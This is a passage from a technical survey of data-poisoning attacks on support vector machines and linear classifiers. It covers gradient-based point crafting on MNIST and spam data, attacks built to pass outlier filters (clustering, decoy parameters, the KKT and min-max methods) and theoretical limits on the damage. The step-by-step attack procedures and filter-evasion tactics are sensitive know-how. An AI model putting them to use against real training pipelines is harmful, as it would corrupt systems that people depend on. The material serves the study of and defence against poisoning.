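These results hold only while every example stays in its group. In the one-feature detector, the weights of the files at 2 and 9 rise as the added file moves away from 10, and they reach the limit of 1 when the added file is at about 14.7. Both files then become error support vectors, others take their place on the margin, and the attacker has to solve a different set of equations. The attacker cannot tell from the gradient at 10 that a file at 24 or beyond would make the SVM label everything benign. Global optimisation, as in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026), is one way to avoid being misled by such flat stretches.

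Cauwenberghs and Poggio can calculate how far a weight may rise before the first example changes group, because every g changes linearly with that weight. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had no comparably easy calculation for a point moving in an arbitrary direction, so they take many small steps of the same length and update the SVM after each one. Examples can still change group between steps, but the next gradient is computed using the correct groups. They rejected the usual approach of trying several step lengths and keeping the best, because re-solving the SVM after large moves could take too much computation.

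### Curved boundaries

The position of the added point enters the equations only through its kernel values k(xᵢ, x_c). Switching to another kernel therefore changes only the derivative of those values with respect to x_c:

- For the linear kernel, xᵢ · x_c, the derivative is xᵢ.
- For the polynomial kernel, (xᵢ · x_c + R)ᵖ, it is p(xᵢ · x_c + R)ᵖ⁻¹ xᵢ.
- For the RBF kernel, exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x_c‖²), it is 2γ k(xᵢ, x_c)(xᵢ − x_c).

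The last two depend on the point's current position. The attack evaluates them at the position before the step, which is accurate enough when steps are short. The same approach works for any differentiable kernel.

The 2012 attack improved on earlier attacks against kernel methods by constructing its points entirely in the space of ordinary inputs. A kernel SVM draws a straight boundary in a space of transformed features, and the earlier attacks constructed their points in that space. But an attacker can submit only ordinary inputs, and the transformation may not map any input to the desired point.

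The choice of kernel also determines whether the attacker gains by moving a poisoning point farther from the other data. With the RBF kernel, a very distant point has little influence on the others, but with the linear kernel, the validation loss can keep rising as the point moves outwards. An attack on a linear SVM therefore needs a bound on the feature values.

### The algorithm from start to finish

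The complete attack on one point runs as follows:

1. Train the SVM on the clean data.
2. Copy an example of the attacked class and give the copy the opposite label.
3. Update the SVM to include the copy at its current position.
4. Compute the gradient of the validation loss and scale it to length 1.
5. Move the copy a fixed small distance in that direction.
6. If the copy has left the feasible set, move it back to the edge.
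7. Repeat from step 3 until a step raises the validation loss by less than a chosen threshold.

The starting point is like a single random label flip, except that the correctly labelled original stays in the training set. It should lie well inside the attacked class, because a copy that starts too close to its new class can become a reserve point. Step 6 comes from the 2014 account, which gives each feature a lower and an upper bound. The 2012 version stopped when the point moved too far from the training data.

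To add several points, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov optimise them one after another. They left to later work optimising all the points together, accounting for how they affect one another, and choosing good starting examples, a problem similar to choosing which labels to flip.

### Two Gaussian classes

The first experiment used two features so the researchers could check the search against a map of every possible position of the attack point. They drew two classes from round Gaussian distributions centred at (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), with a variance of 0.6 in each direction. Each class had 25 training points and 500 validation points. The attack relabelled one point from the positive class as negative and moved it. The researchers tested it on a linear SVM and an RBF SVM with γ = 0.5, both with C = 1.

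To make the map, they retrained the SVM with the added point at positions throughout a square from −5 to 5 on both axes. The maps of hinge loss and classification error looked alike, which supports using hinge loss as a substitute for classification error. Against the linear SVM, the attack moved the point to a corner of the permitted square, from −4 to 4 on both axes, because the loss kept rising outwards. Against the RBF SVM, the point stopped at a good local maximum of the hinge loss, which also had the highest classification error on the map.

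The damage was modest. The colour scales of the error maps reach only about 6 percent for the linear SVM and 3.5 percent for the RBF SVM. Because the classes overlap, even the best possible boundary misclassifies about 2.6 percent of points. Adding one point to 50 clean ones (about 2 percent of the training set) therefore raised the linear SVM's error by a few percentage points at most. The experiment is better evidence that the search finds damaging positions than that the damage is large.

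### Handwritten digits

The paper's best-known result comes from its second experiment. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov trained linear SVMs with C = 1 to separate pairs of MNIST digits (7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0). The features were the pixel values, scaled to between 0 and 1. They trained on 100 images, validated on 500, and tested on the full MNIST test set, which has roughly 2,000 images per pair.

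Adding a single image, about 1 percent of the training set, raised the test error from between 2 and 5 percent to between 15 and 20 percent. The search changed the image's pixels over up to about 400 steps. At the first step the image was still an unmodified, mislabelled copy, and the error was much lower than at the end, so most of the damage came from changing the pixels. The validation error was higher than the test error, which Biggio, Nelson and Laskov attribute to the smaller validation sample. However, the attack was also tuned on those 500 validation images, so it would be expected to work best on them.

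The altered images were blurred but still recognisable as digits. The lower stroke of the 7 straightened until it resembled a 1, the bottom of the 9 grew rounder like an 8, and the 4 gained a faint ring like a 0. In each case the attack made the image look more like the digit it was labelled as. A person checking the data might take such an image for a badly written digit, although the researchers did not test this.

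The 2014 account reports that the single-image result was the best of five searches, each begun from a different starting image. A second experiment added several images in turn, without restarts, and averaged the results over many random draws of the training and validation sets. The error rose steadily as the poisoned share grew to about 8 percent of the combined set. To reach an error of 15 to 20 percent, the attacker needed to poison at least 4 to 6 percent of the combined set, or roughly four to six images instead of one. These averages are a better guide to the attack's usual strength, though results varied widely between runs.

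A random label flip is also a weak baseline. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) compared the 2012 gradient attack with a much simpler one that never trains the victim's model. The simple attack estimates where examples of one class are densest and places points there with the other class's label. On two of the same digit pairs, with 400 training images, it did about as much damage as the gradient attack, and sometimes more when C was 100. The gradient attack took two to three minutes to produce 100 poisoned images (20 percent of the combined set), while the simple one took about 11 seconds. At least for linear classifiers on such data, an attacker may not need the gradient attack. Later researchers also found faster ways to solve the original problem.

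Biggio and colleagues left attacks that use a stand-in model to future work, and *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* later tested them. The poisoned points usually transferred best when the stand-in was regularised about as strongly as the target model. Some of these attacks did more damage than attacks computed directly on the target. The paper attributes this to smoother stand-ins, which can lead gradient ascent to a better local maximum. This is further evidence that direct attacks often stop at a poor one.

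### Why a small training set flatters the attack

A training set of 100 images favours the attacker in several ways, most obviously because one added image makes up about 1 percent of the data. MNIST has about 12,000 training images for a pair of digits, so one added image would make up less than 0.01 percent. An added point's weight can't exceed C however large the training set is, while the number of correctly labelled examples that can counteract it grows with the set.

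The number of features also matters. A linear SVM on these images has 784 weights but only 100 training examples. Margin support vectors can cancel a move only along the differences between them, and 100 images have at most 99 independent differences, so nothing offsets the added image in at least 685 directions. Some of these are useless to an attacker because some pixels are black in almost every image, but many are probably useful. In the Gaussian experiment, with 50 training points and only two features, two margin support vectors leave one such direction. This difference may largely explain why one point did so much more damage to the digit classifiers.

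Small samples also make the results noisy, and the best of five noisy runs will look better than a typical one. The single-image result shows that one well-chosen example can badly damage an SVM trained on little data, but it is poor evidence of how much damage 1 percent poisoned data would do to a classifier trained on thousands of examples. The damage also depends on the dataset. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) reports that the leading attacks on linear models perform similarly on any one dataset, but that their performance varies widely between datasets.

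The hinge loss contributes to the problem because an example keeps its full influence on the boundary however far it lies on the wrong side. Biggio and colleagues suggested testing bounded losses such as the ramp loss, which stops growing beyond a certain point, so that a badly fitting example no longer influences the boundary. However, training is then no longer a convex problem and takes more computation.

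### Labels and real objects

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov named two obstacles to using the attack in practice. The first is that the attacker must control the label of the added point. An attacker can send a spam filter any message, for example, but can't make its users mark that message as legitimate. The attacker would then need a point that raises the classifier's error and that whoever assigns the labels will mislabel. The 2012 algorithm has no constraint to ensure the mislabeling. Such a constraint would matter for the blurred digits, because the attack starts from an image that most people would label correctly.

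The second obstacle is the inverse feature-mapping problem. The algorithm produces a list of feature values, but the attacker has to submit a real object that yields those values when the victim's software processes it. This is easy for the digits, because the features are the pixels and any list of values between 0 and 1 is an image. Spam filters and many other systems compute their features through normalisation and other steps that are hard to reverse, so a small move in feature space may not correspond to any possible message. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov left the problem open.

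How hard it is to make a real file that matches a crafted training point depends on the features. The 2014 account includes a detector that counts keywords in the structure of PDF files. An attacker can raise many of those counts by adding comments or pages, but removing keywords could break the file. Other detectors count n-grams, which are short overlapping sequences of bytes or characters, so a single edit changes several counts at once. For features like these, Biggio and colleagues suggested editing the real object at every step of the search and choosing the edit whose features come closest to where the gradient points. They proposed this for attacks that disguise files after training, but the same procedure could ensure that a poisoned training point corresponds to a real file throughout the search.

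## Attacks that pass outlier filters

Even if an attacker can turn crafted features into real files, the developer may remove unusual files before training. The gradient attack on linear SVMs does little to avoid this filtering, since it often pushes points to the edge of the permitted range. *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019) notes that such points can lie far from the genuine data, which makes them easy to identify as outliers.

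Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, measured how much a filter helps against a similar gradient attack on a linear classifier. The filter compares the training data with a set of trusted examples. In one version, it removes any example whose distance to its fifth-nearest trusted example with the same label is above a cut-off. The table shows the test error when the cut-off lets through about 99 percent of genuine emails or 90 percent of genuine digit images. The poisoning budget is given as a percentage of the clean set's size.

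| Data | No poison | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, no filter | 11.2% | 16.0% | 17.4% | 19.5% |
| Spam, filter | 11.4% | 11.4% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Digits 1 and 7, no filter | 3.7% | 8.7% | 21.0% | 39.1% |
| Digits 1 and 7, filter | 4.4% | 6.6% | 7.4% | 7.9% |

The filter prevented all of the damage on the spam data and most of it on the digits. However, the trusted set was as large as the training set in both experiments (200 emails and 800 images), so the developer could have trained on the trusted data instead.

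Paudice and colleagues also found that flipped labels are much harder to detect than optimised points. Label flips did less damage than optimised points without a filter, but more with one. The optimised points failed because they were chosen without regard to the filter. Later the same year, another group designed attacks that took the filter into account.

### Five filters

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) consider a developer who has no trusted data. The developer fits a filter to the clean and poisoned examples together, removes the 5 percent of each class with the highest anomaly scores, and trains a linear SVM on the rest. They tested five filters. In the table, μ₊ and μ₋ are the centres (averages) of the two classes, and μ_y is the centre of the class given by the example's label.

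| Filter | Anomaly score of example (x, y) |
|---|---|
| Distance to class centre | ‖x − μ_y‖ |
| Slab | Absolute value of (μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ_y) |
| Training loss | Hinge loss of (x, y) under an SVM trained on the unfiltered data |
| Singular value decomposition (SVD) | Length of the part of x that lies outside the main directions of the data |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance from x to its fifth-nearest neighbour |

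The slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two class centres, which matters when there are many features. Suppose that 100 features vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. A genuine example then typically lies about 10 units from its class centre but only about 1 unit from it along any given line. A filter on total distance has to accept points 10 units away, so an attacker can move a point that far towards the other class without it being removed, whereas the slab filter would catch it.

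The loss filter is similar, but training determines its direction. The SVD filter assumes that a few directions account for most of the clean data. It keeps the fewest directions that explain 95 percent of the data's total squared length. As defined, the SVD and nearest-neighbour scores do not use the label, so a mislabelled copy of a genuine email gets the same score as the original.

### Clusters and constraints

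The nearest-neighbour filter is the easiest to evade. In the six-file malware detector, every genuine file is 1 unit from its nearest neighbour, while a single inserted file at 29 is 19 units from its own, so the filter would remove it. If the attacker inserts two files at 29, each has a neighbour at distance zero, and the filter would remove a genuine file first. If the filter uses the fifth-nearest neighbour instead, six copies have the same effect.

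Clustering also helps poison pass the SVD and loss filters. A group of identical points is more likely than a single point to influence which directions the SVD filter treats as normal. The loss filter uses an SVM already trained on the poison, and because fitting one point in a cluster fits them all, doing so reduces the training loss more than fitting a single point would. The loss filter fails on the six-file detector when C = 1 and one benign-labelled file is inserted at 29, because the SVM then classifies every file as benign. The inserted file has zero loss and the three malicious files have a loss of 2 each, so the filter would remove a malicious file and keep the poison.

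The distance and slab filters depend on class averages, which a small cluster hardly moves. If 30 poisoned points join a class of 1,000, the centre shifts by about 3 percent of the distance to them. This stability lets the attacker work out in advance which points will pass. Koh and colleagues therefore write both filters as constraints on the attacker's optimisation. The attacker fits the filters, searches for the most damaging points that satisfy them, refits the filters with those points included, and repeats. Refitting raised the final error on spam by only a few percentage points, so in most experiments they fit the filters once, on clean data.

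Word counts must be whole numbers, which complicates attacks on text data. The attack finds fractional counts and then rounds them at random, so that 0.1 becomes 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. This preserves the average count but raises the average squared count from 0.01 to 0.1. Over thousands of words, the increase can push an email past the distance filter. Koh and colleagues solve this by limiting the expected squared distance after rounding. For a count x between the whole numbers k and k + 1, the expected square is (2k + 1)x − k(k + 1). This is linear in x within each interval, so a linear programme can enforce the limit. They also use each rounded email two or three times to keep the poisoned emails clustered.

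### Why two distinct points are enough

Koh and colleagues prove that clustering the poisoned points doesn't weaken the attack on a two-class SVM, even though the attacker can no longer spread the points out. If some set of poisoned points makes the SVM learn particular weights, the attacker can produce the same weights with no more points than before, all placed at two locations, one for each label.

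The proof uses the gradient of the training objective, which is zero at the learned weights w. An example that violates its margin contributes −y x to this gradient, and an example beyond its margin contributes nothing. If m poisoned points with the label +1 violate their margins, together they contribute −m times their average position, so replacing them with m copies of the average point leaves the gradient at zero. Regularisation gives the objective a single minimum, so the SVM learns the same weights as before.

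The average point must also violate its margin and pass the filter. It violates its margin because a linear classifier's score for an average of points is the average of their scores. It passes the filter if the set of permitted points is convex, because a convex set contains every average of its members. The permitted set is convex for every filter in the table except nearest neighbours, which the copies pass anyway. The same argument applies to the label −1. A point exactly on its margin can contribute any fraction of −y x, so the theorem allows fractional numbers of copies.

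The result also covers logistic regression. For an SVM with k classes, the attack needs at most k(k − 1) distinct points, or 90 for ten digits. The theorem treats the filter as fixed, although moving the poison changes it slightly. Koh and colleagues expect this change to help the attacker, since clusters tend to look normal. A developer could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker could get around this by adding a little noise to each copy.

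### The influence attack

Finding the best points is still a bilevel problem, and Koh and colleagues give three approximate solutions. The influence attack is a gradient search like the 2012 attack. It starts from random label flips that pass the filters, follows the gradient of the test loss, and moves any point that leaves the feasible set back to the nearest position inside it.

The gradient of the test loss with respect to a poisoned point is −gᵀH⁻¹M, where g is the gradient of the test loss with respect to the weights, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and M measures how moving the point changes its contribution to the training gradient. Up to sign and scale, H⁻¹M is the change in the trained weights when the point moves. The hinge loss is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere, which makes H uninformative. The attack therefore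 replaces the hinge loss with a smooth approximation, δ log(1 + exp((1 − y w·x)/δ)), which approaches the hinge loss as δ shrinks.

Because the attack uses only two distinct points, it computes two gradients per step instead of one for every poisoned example. Each step is still slow because it requires a calculation with H⁻¹ and a projection onto the feasible set. The attack took 286 minutes on a graphics processor to raise the error on the Enron spam dataset to 17 percent, and it was too slow to run on the larger IMDB dataset of film reviews. Like the 2012 attack, it can stop at a poor local maximum.

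### The KKT attack

The KKT attack, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker optimality conditions, avoids this search by choosing the victim's final weights first. These "decoy" parameters have a high test error but a low loss on the clean training data. The attacker then looks for poisoned points that would make the SVM learn the decoy parameters.

To find decoys, Koh and colleagues select test examples by their loss under the clean classifier, flip their labels, add several copies of each to the clean training data, and train on the result. The flipped labels raise the test error. The loss on the clean data stays low if the number of flipped copies m is small compared with the number of clean examples n, or if the clean classifier already fits the flipped labels well:

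clean loss of decoy ≤ clean loss of original + (m/n) · (original's loss on the flipped copies).

The decoy minimises the total loss on clean and flipped examples together, so its total can't exceed the original classifier's. The decoy also needs a low loss on the clean examples, because a small amount of poison can't make the SVM learn weights that fit the rest of the data badly. The researchers varied the number of copies and the loss threshold to make 99 candidate decoys for the Enron dataset, and kept 48 after discarding the clearly inferior ones.

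For a given decoy w, let g be the average gradient of the hinge loss over the clean data, λ the regularisation strength, and ε₊ and ε₋ the two groups of poisoned points as shares of the clean set. The attack looks for positions x₊ and x₋ that minimise

‖g + λw − ε₊x₊ + ε₋x₋‖².

If this reaches zero, the decoy satisfies the optimality condition and the SVM learns it. Both points must pass the filters and must not lie beyond their margins, where they would have no effect. When ε₊ and ε₋, the amounts of poison with each label, are fixed, the problem is convex and standard software solves it quickly. The researchers tried seven ways of dividing the poison between the two labels.

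Decoys also help the attacker get past the loss filter, which scores points using weights that the SVM learns only after the attack. A successful attack moves those weights close to the decoy, so the attacker can choose poisoned points that have a low loss under the decoy. Points chosen for a low loss under the current weights would hardly change the SVM.

The KKT attack reached 17 percent error on Enron in 27 seconds, without a graphics processor. It depends on finding good decoys, a limitation that *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) also points out. The decoys don't have to be fully attainable, since aiming for a very damaging decoy and falling short sometimes did more harm than reaching a modest one. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) describes another attack that steers the victim towards chosen weights. This attack adds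 points one at a time instead of fixing their number in advance, and the paper gives a lower bound on how many points any attack would need.

### The min-max attack

The min-max attack changes the attacker's objective so that the attacker and the victim optimise the same quantity. If the training and test data come from the same distribution, the test loss is close to the average loss on the clean training data. Since losses are never negative, adding the loss on the poison can only increase the total:

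clean loss ≤ clean loss + ε · (average loss on the poison).

The attacker maximises the right-hand side, which is the victim's training loss up to a constant factor, while the victim minimises it. For a convex loss, simple gradient steps solve this minimax problem. At each step, the attack finds the permitted point with the highest loss under the current weights, updates the weights as if that point were in the training data, and, after a warm-up period, adds the point to the poison.

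Jacob Steinhardt, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang published a basic version of the attack in 2017. With a small budget, it tends to choose poison points that the victim never learns to fit. These points make the total loss high, but the loss on clean data rises little, and the loss filter removes the points because their own loss is high. The improved version only allows points with a loss of at most 0.25 under a decoy model. These points pull the SVM towards the decoy and have a low loss once the SVM reaches it.

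On Enron, this attack took 28 minutes to process its first decoy, which already gave an error of 23.0 percent. It chooses each point's label as it goes, so it also works with many classes. On all ten MNIST digits, it raised the error from 7.5 to 13.7 percent against the loss filter. It suits only indiscriminate poisoning because it uses training loss in place of test loss, while the influence and KKT attacks can also target a chosen set of test inputs.

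### Results with the filters in place

The main experiments used 4,137 training emails from Enron and 25,000 film reviews from IMDB. The attacker could add up to 3 percent of the clean set (2.9 percent of the combined set), or 124 poisoned emails and 750 poisoned reviews. Each filter removes 5 percent of the Enron data, about 213 emails, which is more than the attacker adds. The researchers ran each filter separately, and the table gives the lowest test error that each attack achieved against any of the five filters.

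| Attack | Enron error | IMDB error | Time to reach 17% on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 11.9% | – |
| Influence | 18.3% | Too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

The influence attack did better on Enron when it refitted the filters at each step, reaching an error of 21 or 23 percent (the paper gives both figures). It was much weaker on other data, raising the error on a set of dog and fish images from 1 to 8 percent and having no appreciable effect on the digits 1 and 7.

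The distance filter was essential because without it an attacker could place points arbitrarily far away. The slab filter lowered the error by a few percentage points on every dataset the influence attack targeted, and the loss filter did the same on Enron. The SVD and nearest-neighbour filters added almost no protection.

Earlier attacks did much worse against these filters. Koh and colleagues modified the older gradient attack to pass the distance and slab filters, but it never raised the Enron error above 10 percent. The basic min-max attack reached 10.0 percent against the loss filter, even with the improved rounding. Koh and colleagues call the existing attacks ineffective, although 10 percent is more than three times the clean error. A version of ALFA, the label-flipping attack, raised the error by only 2 percentage points against the distance filter alone.

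Together, the ALFA result and the study by Paudice and colleagues suggest that label flips do more damage than optimised points that a filter removes, and less than optimised points designed to pass it. Paudice and colleagues found that flips are the greater danger once a filter is in place, which seems to conflict with the ALFA result, but they compared flips with points optimised without regard to the filter, and allowed budgets of up to 20 percent. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, a study of targeted attacks on neural networks, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) also accept that clustered or optimised poison can easily defeat filters based on distance.

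### When stronger regularisation helps the attacker

Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation generally increased the test error when the victim used the distance filter, even though regularisation keeps the weights small and limits how far any one example can change them. They used poison designed for a regularisation strength of λ = 0.09 and varied the victim's λ from 0.009 to 0.9. A large λ corresponds to a small C in the earlier formulation. At λ = 0.009, the influence attack caused less than 10 percent error on Enron, while the min-max attack still caused 22 percent.

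The poison and the filter were the same at every setting, so the difference must come from the training. Koh and colleagues suggest that a heavily regularised SVM can't fit both the small poisoned group and the clean data, so it fits the clean data worse. They also conclude that the attacks don't rely on overfitting, which stronger regularisation would reduce. Stronger regularisation (a smaller C) limits the influence of each clean example as much as that of each poisoned one, so it gives the clean examples no obvious advantage. It could, however, make the loss filter more effective at removing the poison.

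This appears to contradict *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, in which the SVM with the larger C, and so the weaker regularisation, was more vulnerable. It also differs from later results on logistic regression. In *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021), the test error rose only slightly under attack when λ was large. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) argues that studies which fix λ in advance are too pessimistic. In its experiments, the developer tunes λ on a small trusted set, and the attacker, who knows this, tries to raise the error on the same set. The chosen λ increased with the amount of poison and reduced the damage. If λ was too high, however, accuracy fell even without an attack.

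Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say that their results aren't directly comparable with those on Enron because the threat models differ. Their attacker faces no outlier filter, and their developer has trusted data. Regularisation probably helps most against attacks that use a few points with extreme features. An attack that has to pass a distance filter relies less on such points.

### How much the attacker has to know

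In the Enron and IMDB experiments, the attacker knows the clean training set, the test set, the training procedure and the regularisation strength. Koh and colleagues argue that a secure system should withstand even an attacker who knows this much. This is a reasonable way to test a defence, but the results are a poor guide to what an outsider with less knowledge could do.

Access to the test set is an especially large advantage. The decoys come from test examples with flipped labels, and the attacker keeps whichever decoy gives the highest test error. The reported error is therefore measured on the same emails the attack was tuned on. Enron has only 1,035 test emails and more than 5,000 features, so the attack could do less damage on new emails. This is less of a concern for IMDB, which has 25,000 test reviews.

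Koh and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker is wrong about the training procedure. In one test, the victim made a single pass through the data instead of training until the loss stopped falling. In another, it used the logistic loss instead of the hinge loss. All three attacks stayed effective against four of the filters, but the loss filter greatly reduced the damage. An attacker who is unsure of the victim's model would have to leave a larger safety margin against that filter, which would probably make the attack less damaging.

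As in the 2012 attack, the attacker also chooses the labels. The poisoned examples do not have to look real to a person, because Koh and colleagues assume that there is too much data for anyone to read. The filters work on word counts, and a set of counts may not correspond to any grammatical email.

The nearest-neighbour filter that Koh and colleagues used is weaker than the one Paudice and colleagues used, because it counts poisoned points as neighbours. If a filter measures distances only to trusted examples, an attacker can't evade it by clustering poisoned points together. The attacker would have to place each point near genuine data, which limits the damage it can do. Koh and colleagues leave open whether a small trusted set is enough to stop such attacks without discarding too many unusual but genuine examples.

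### Damage against detectability

The most direct recent evidence on this trade-off dates from January 2026 and concerns regression, in which a model predicts a number instead of a class. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, give the attacker the objective

α · damage − (1 − α) · detection risk,

with both terms rescaled to similar sizes. At α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage. The detection risk is lowest when the poisoned points lie about one typical prediction error above or below the clean regression line, where many genuine points also lie.

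The researchers attacked models that predict loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and energy use. Without a defence, lower values of α, which make the poisoned points harder to detect, led to less error. With a defence, the attacks that were harder to detect often did more harm. At α = 0.1, most defences made the model less accurate than it was with no defence. One of them, TRIM, repeatedly trains on the points with the lowest errors. In a simple example, it removed genuine points and kept the poisoned ones. The attacker didn't need to know which defence was in use.

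An attacker can make up for the weaker effect of each point by adding more points. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider this realistic when the data come from many sensors with the same security flaw. Their proposed defence, BayesClean, rejects points outside a band based on the model's uncertainty. It did better than most alternatives when more than 20 to 30 percent of the combined set was poisoned. Classifiers may behave differently, because an attacker can shift a regression label slightly but can only keep or flip a two-class label.

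An attack's detectability also depends on the detector. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025), which covers models that generate data, states that no standard measure of stealth exists and proposes a simple scale. On this scale, the most obvious attacks change the number of examples, subtler ones change how often a feature occurs, and even subtler ones change only how features occur together. The influence, KKT and min-max attacks all add examples, so they would rank among the most obvious, even though they pass all five filters.

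Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that effective poisoning is always detectable. They prove that a statistical test can detect, with better than even odds, whether someone has poisoned a once-clean data source. Attacks can still pass filters because they assume the developer starts with clean data, their framework centres on backdoors, and detecting that a dataset contains poison is easier than finding the poisoned examples.

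A developer can still detect poison that passes every filter by the drop in accuracy, even without clean test data. If poisoning raised a spam filter's error from 3 to 24 percent, a test on a held-out part of the poisoned data would show most of the rise, because about 97 percent of those emails would be clean.

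## Why some datasets are easy to poison and others are not

The attacks that are so damaging on Enron have little effect on some other linear classifiers, even when the developer uses no filter. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang, Tian and Evans (2023) ran the influence, KKT and min-max attacks, and a fourth attack described below, against linear SVMs on seven datasets. The attacker could add poisoned points equal to 3 percent of the clean set. The best attack raised error by less than 3 percentage points on two pairs of MNIST digits (1 and 7, 6 and 9), but by 32 points on Enron. The four attacks usually did about equally well on any one dataset, which suggests that the difference in damage between datasets comes from the data.

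Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, falls somewhere in between, but exactly where depends on the measure. The attacker in these experiments can see the test data. Dogfish has only 600 test images but 2,048 features, so the attack overfits the test images. The error reached 31.8 percent on them but only 6.5 percent on the clean training images. Suya and colleagues therefore took both errors into account, and report the increase as 7.9 points in one place and about 9 in another. On the test images alone, Dogfish would look about as vulnerable as Enron.

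### The best possible attack

The digits may be hard to poison, or researchers may not have found the right attack yet. To separate these explanations, Suya and colleagues define an optimal attack. Let S be the clean training set, ε the poisoning budget as a share of the clean set, and F the feasible set. A finite-sample optimal attack chooses the poisoned examples P that

maximise Risk(h_P), subject to P ⊆ F and |P| ≤ ε|S|,

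where h_P is the classifier with the lowest training loss on S and P together, and Risk is its error rate on new clean examples.

The distributional version replaces both sets with probability distributions. The clean data follow a distribution μ, and the attacker chooses a distribution ν over the feasible set and a weight δ of at most ε. The victim then picks the classifier that minimises L(h; μ) + δ·L(h; ν), where L is the expected loss. This removes the randomness of sampling a training set and makes exact results possible.

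The two versions nearly agree when the training set is large. If the average loss on the sample is within τ of the expected loss for every classifier, the errors that the two optimal attacks achieve differ by at most 2ρ√(τ/b), and τ shrinks as the sample grows. Here b measures how strongly the loss curves around its minimum (regularisation guarantees some curvature), and ρ limits how fast the error rate can change with the classifier's parameters.

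An optimal attacker can usually use the whole budget without weakening the attack. Suppose the best attack needs only 2 percent when the budget is 3 percent. If the feasible set contains all possible clean data, the attacker can use the remaining 1 percent for points that imitate the victim's existing mixture of clean and poisoned data. This scales up the training loss but doesn't change which classifier minimises it. A filter that rejects some clean data can make this impossible, but the attacker can still add points whose effects on the classifier cancel out, provided such points are feasible and the set of classifiers is convex. An optimal attack therefore never gets weaker as the budget grows. Several known attacks got weaker on Enron as the budget grew, so they can't be optimal.

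### Reversing a one-dimensional classifier

Suya and colleagues work out the optimal attack exactly for one simple case. The data have one feature, and the two classes are equally common and normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ. The classifier minimises the hinge loss without regularisation. Its score is either x + b or −x + b, so it can move its boundary or reverse its labels but can't change how steep the score is. The attacker can place points anywhere between −u and u, with either label.

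With class centres at −3 and 3, σ = 1 and a poisoning budget of 3 percent, the clean classifier puts its boundary at 0 and labels everything to the right as positive. To reverse these labels, the attacker adds negative points at u and positive points at −u. Each poison point has a loss of 1 + u under the correct rule and 0 under the reversed one. On clean data, the average loss is about 0.01 for the correct rule and 4.00 for the reversed rule. With u = 20, the poison adds 0.03 × 21 = 0.63 to the loss of the correct rule, far less than the gap of about 3.99 between the two rules. To close that gap, the attacker must raise u to about 132 or, with u = 20, raise the budget to about 19 percent.

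When the attacker can't reverse the labels, the best attack puts all the poison at one end to push the boundary. All examples that violate their margins exert equal force, so the boundary moves until enough additional clean examples violate theirs to balance the poison. If the centres are at −m and m, the distance s that it moves satisfies

½Φ((s − m + 1)/σ) − ½Φ((−s − m + 1)/σ) = ε,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The resulting error is ½Φ((s − m)/σ) + ½Φ((−s − m)/σ), compared with Φ(m/σ) after a reversal. The table applies these formulas to centres at −3 and 3 with a 3 percent budget.

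| σ | Clean error | Worst error without reversal | u needed for reversal | Error after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% | 0.32% | 132 | 99.87% |
| 1.5 | 2.28% | 2.45% | 130 | 97.72% |
| 3 | 15.87% | 15.97% | 121 | 84.13% |

Without a reversal, the optimal attack adds less than 0.2 percentage points in every row. Suya and colleagues stress, and show in simulations, that the error under attack falls as the distance between the centres grows relative to σ. In this example, however, most of that fall comes from the lower clean error. The ratio also doesn't determine how easy a reversal is. With centres at −1 and 1 and σ = 1, the ratio is the same as in the last row, but a reversal needs a u of only about 53.

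The fixed slope makes the result all-or-nothing. In a real SVM, the slope can also flatten, as it did in the six-file malware detector when a benign-labelled file at 29 drove it to zero. In simulations without the fixed slope, moving the poison further out gradually flattened the classifier. This brought the scores of the two classes closer together, so a small shift of the boundary caused more mistakes. The damage grew steadily with u and was greater when the classes overlapped more. The theorem doesn't cover this case, which is closer to how people train SVMs in practice.

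### Separation, spread and room for the attacker

To apply these ideas to data with many features, Suya and colleagues project everything onto the weight vector w of the clean classifier. They then measure three quantities:

- Projected separation (Sep) is the distance between the two classes' average values of w·x.
- Projected spread (SD) is the standard deviation of w·x within the classes, with each class's variance weighted by how common the class is.
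- Projected constraint size (Size) is the difference between the largest and smallest values of w·x in the feasible set.

Multiplying w by a constant changes Sep, SD and Size but not the classifier's predictions, so they compare datasets by the ratios Sep/SD and Sep/Size. A dataset with high ratios should be hard to poison. In the six-file detector, the class averages are 8 units apart and the spread is about 0.8, so Sep/SD is 9.8. Sep/Size is 0.8 if the attacker can insert scores from 0 to 10, and 0.28 if the range extends to 29.

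These quantities also appear in an upper bound on the error of any attack. For the hinge loss, and leaving out regularisation, it is

error under attack ≤ clean hinge loss + ε(1 + Size).

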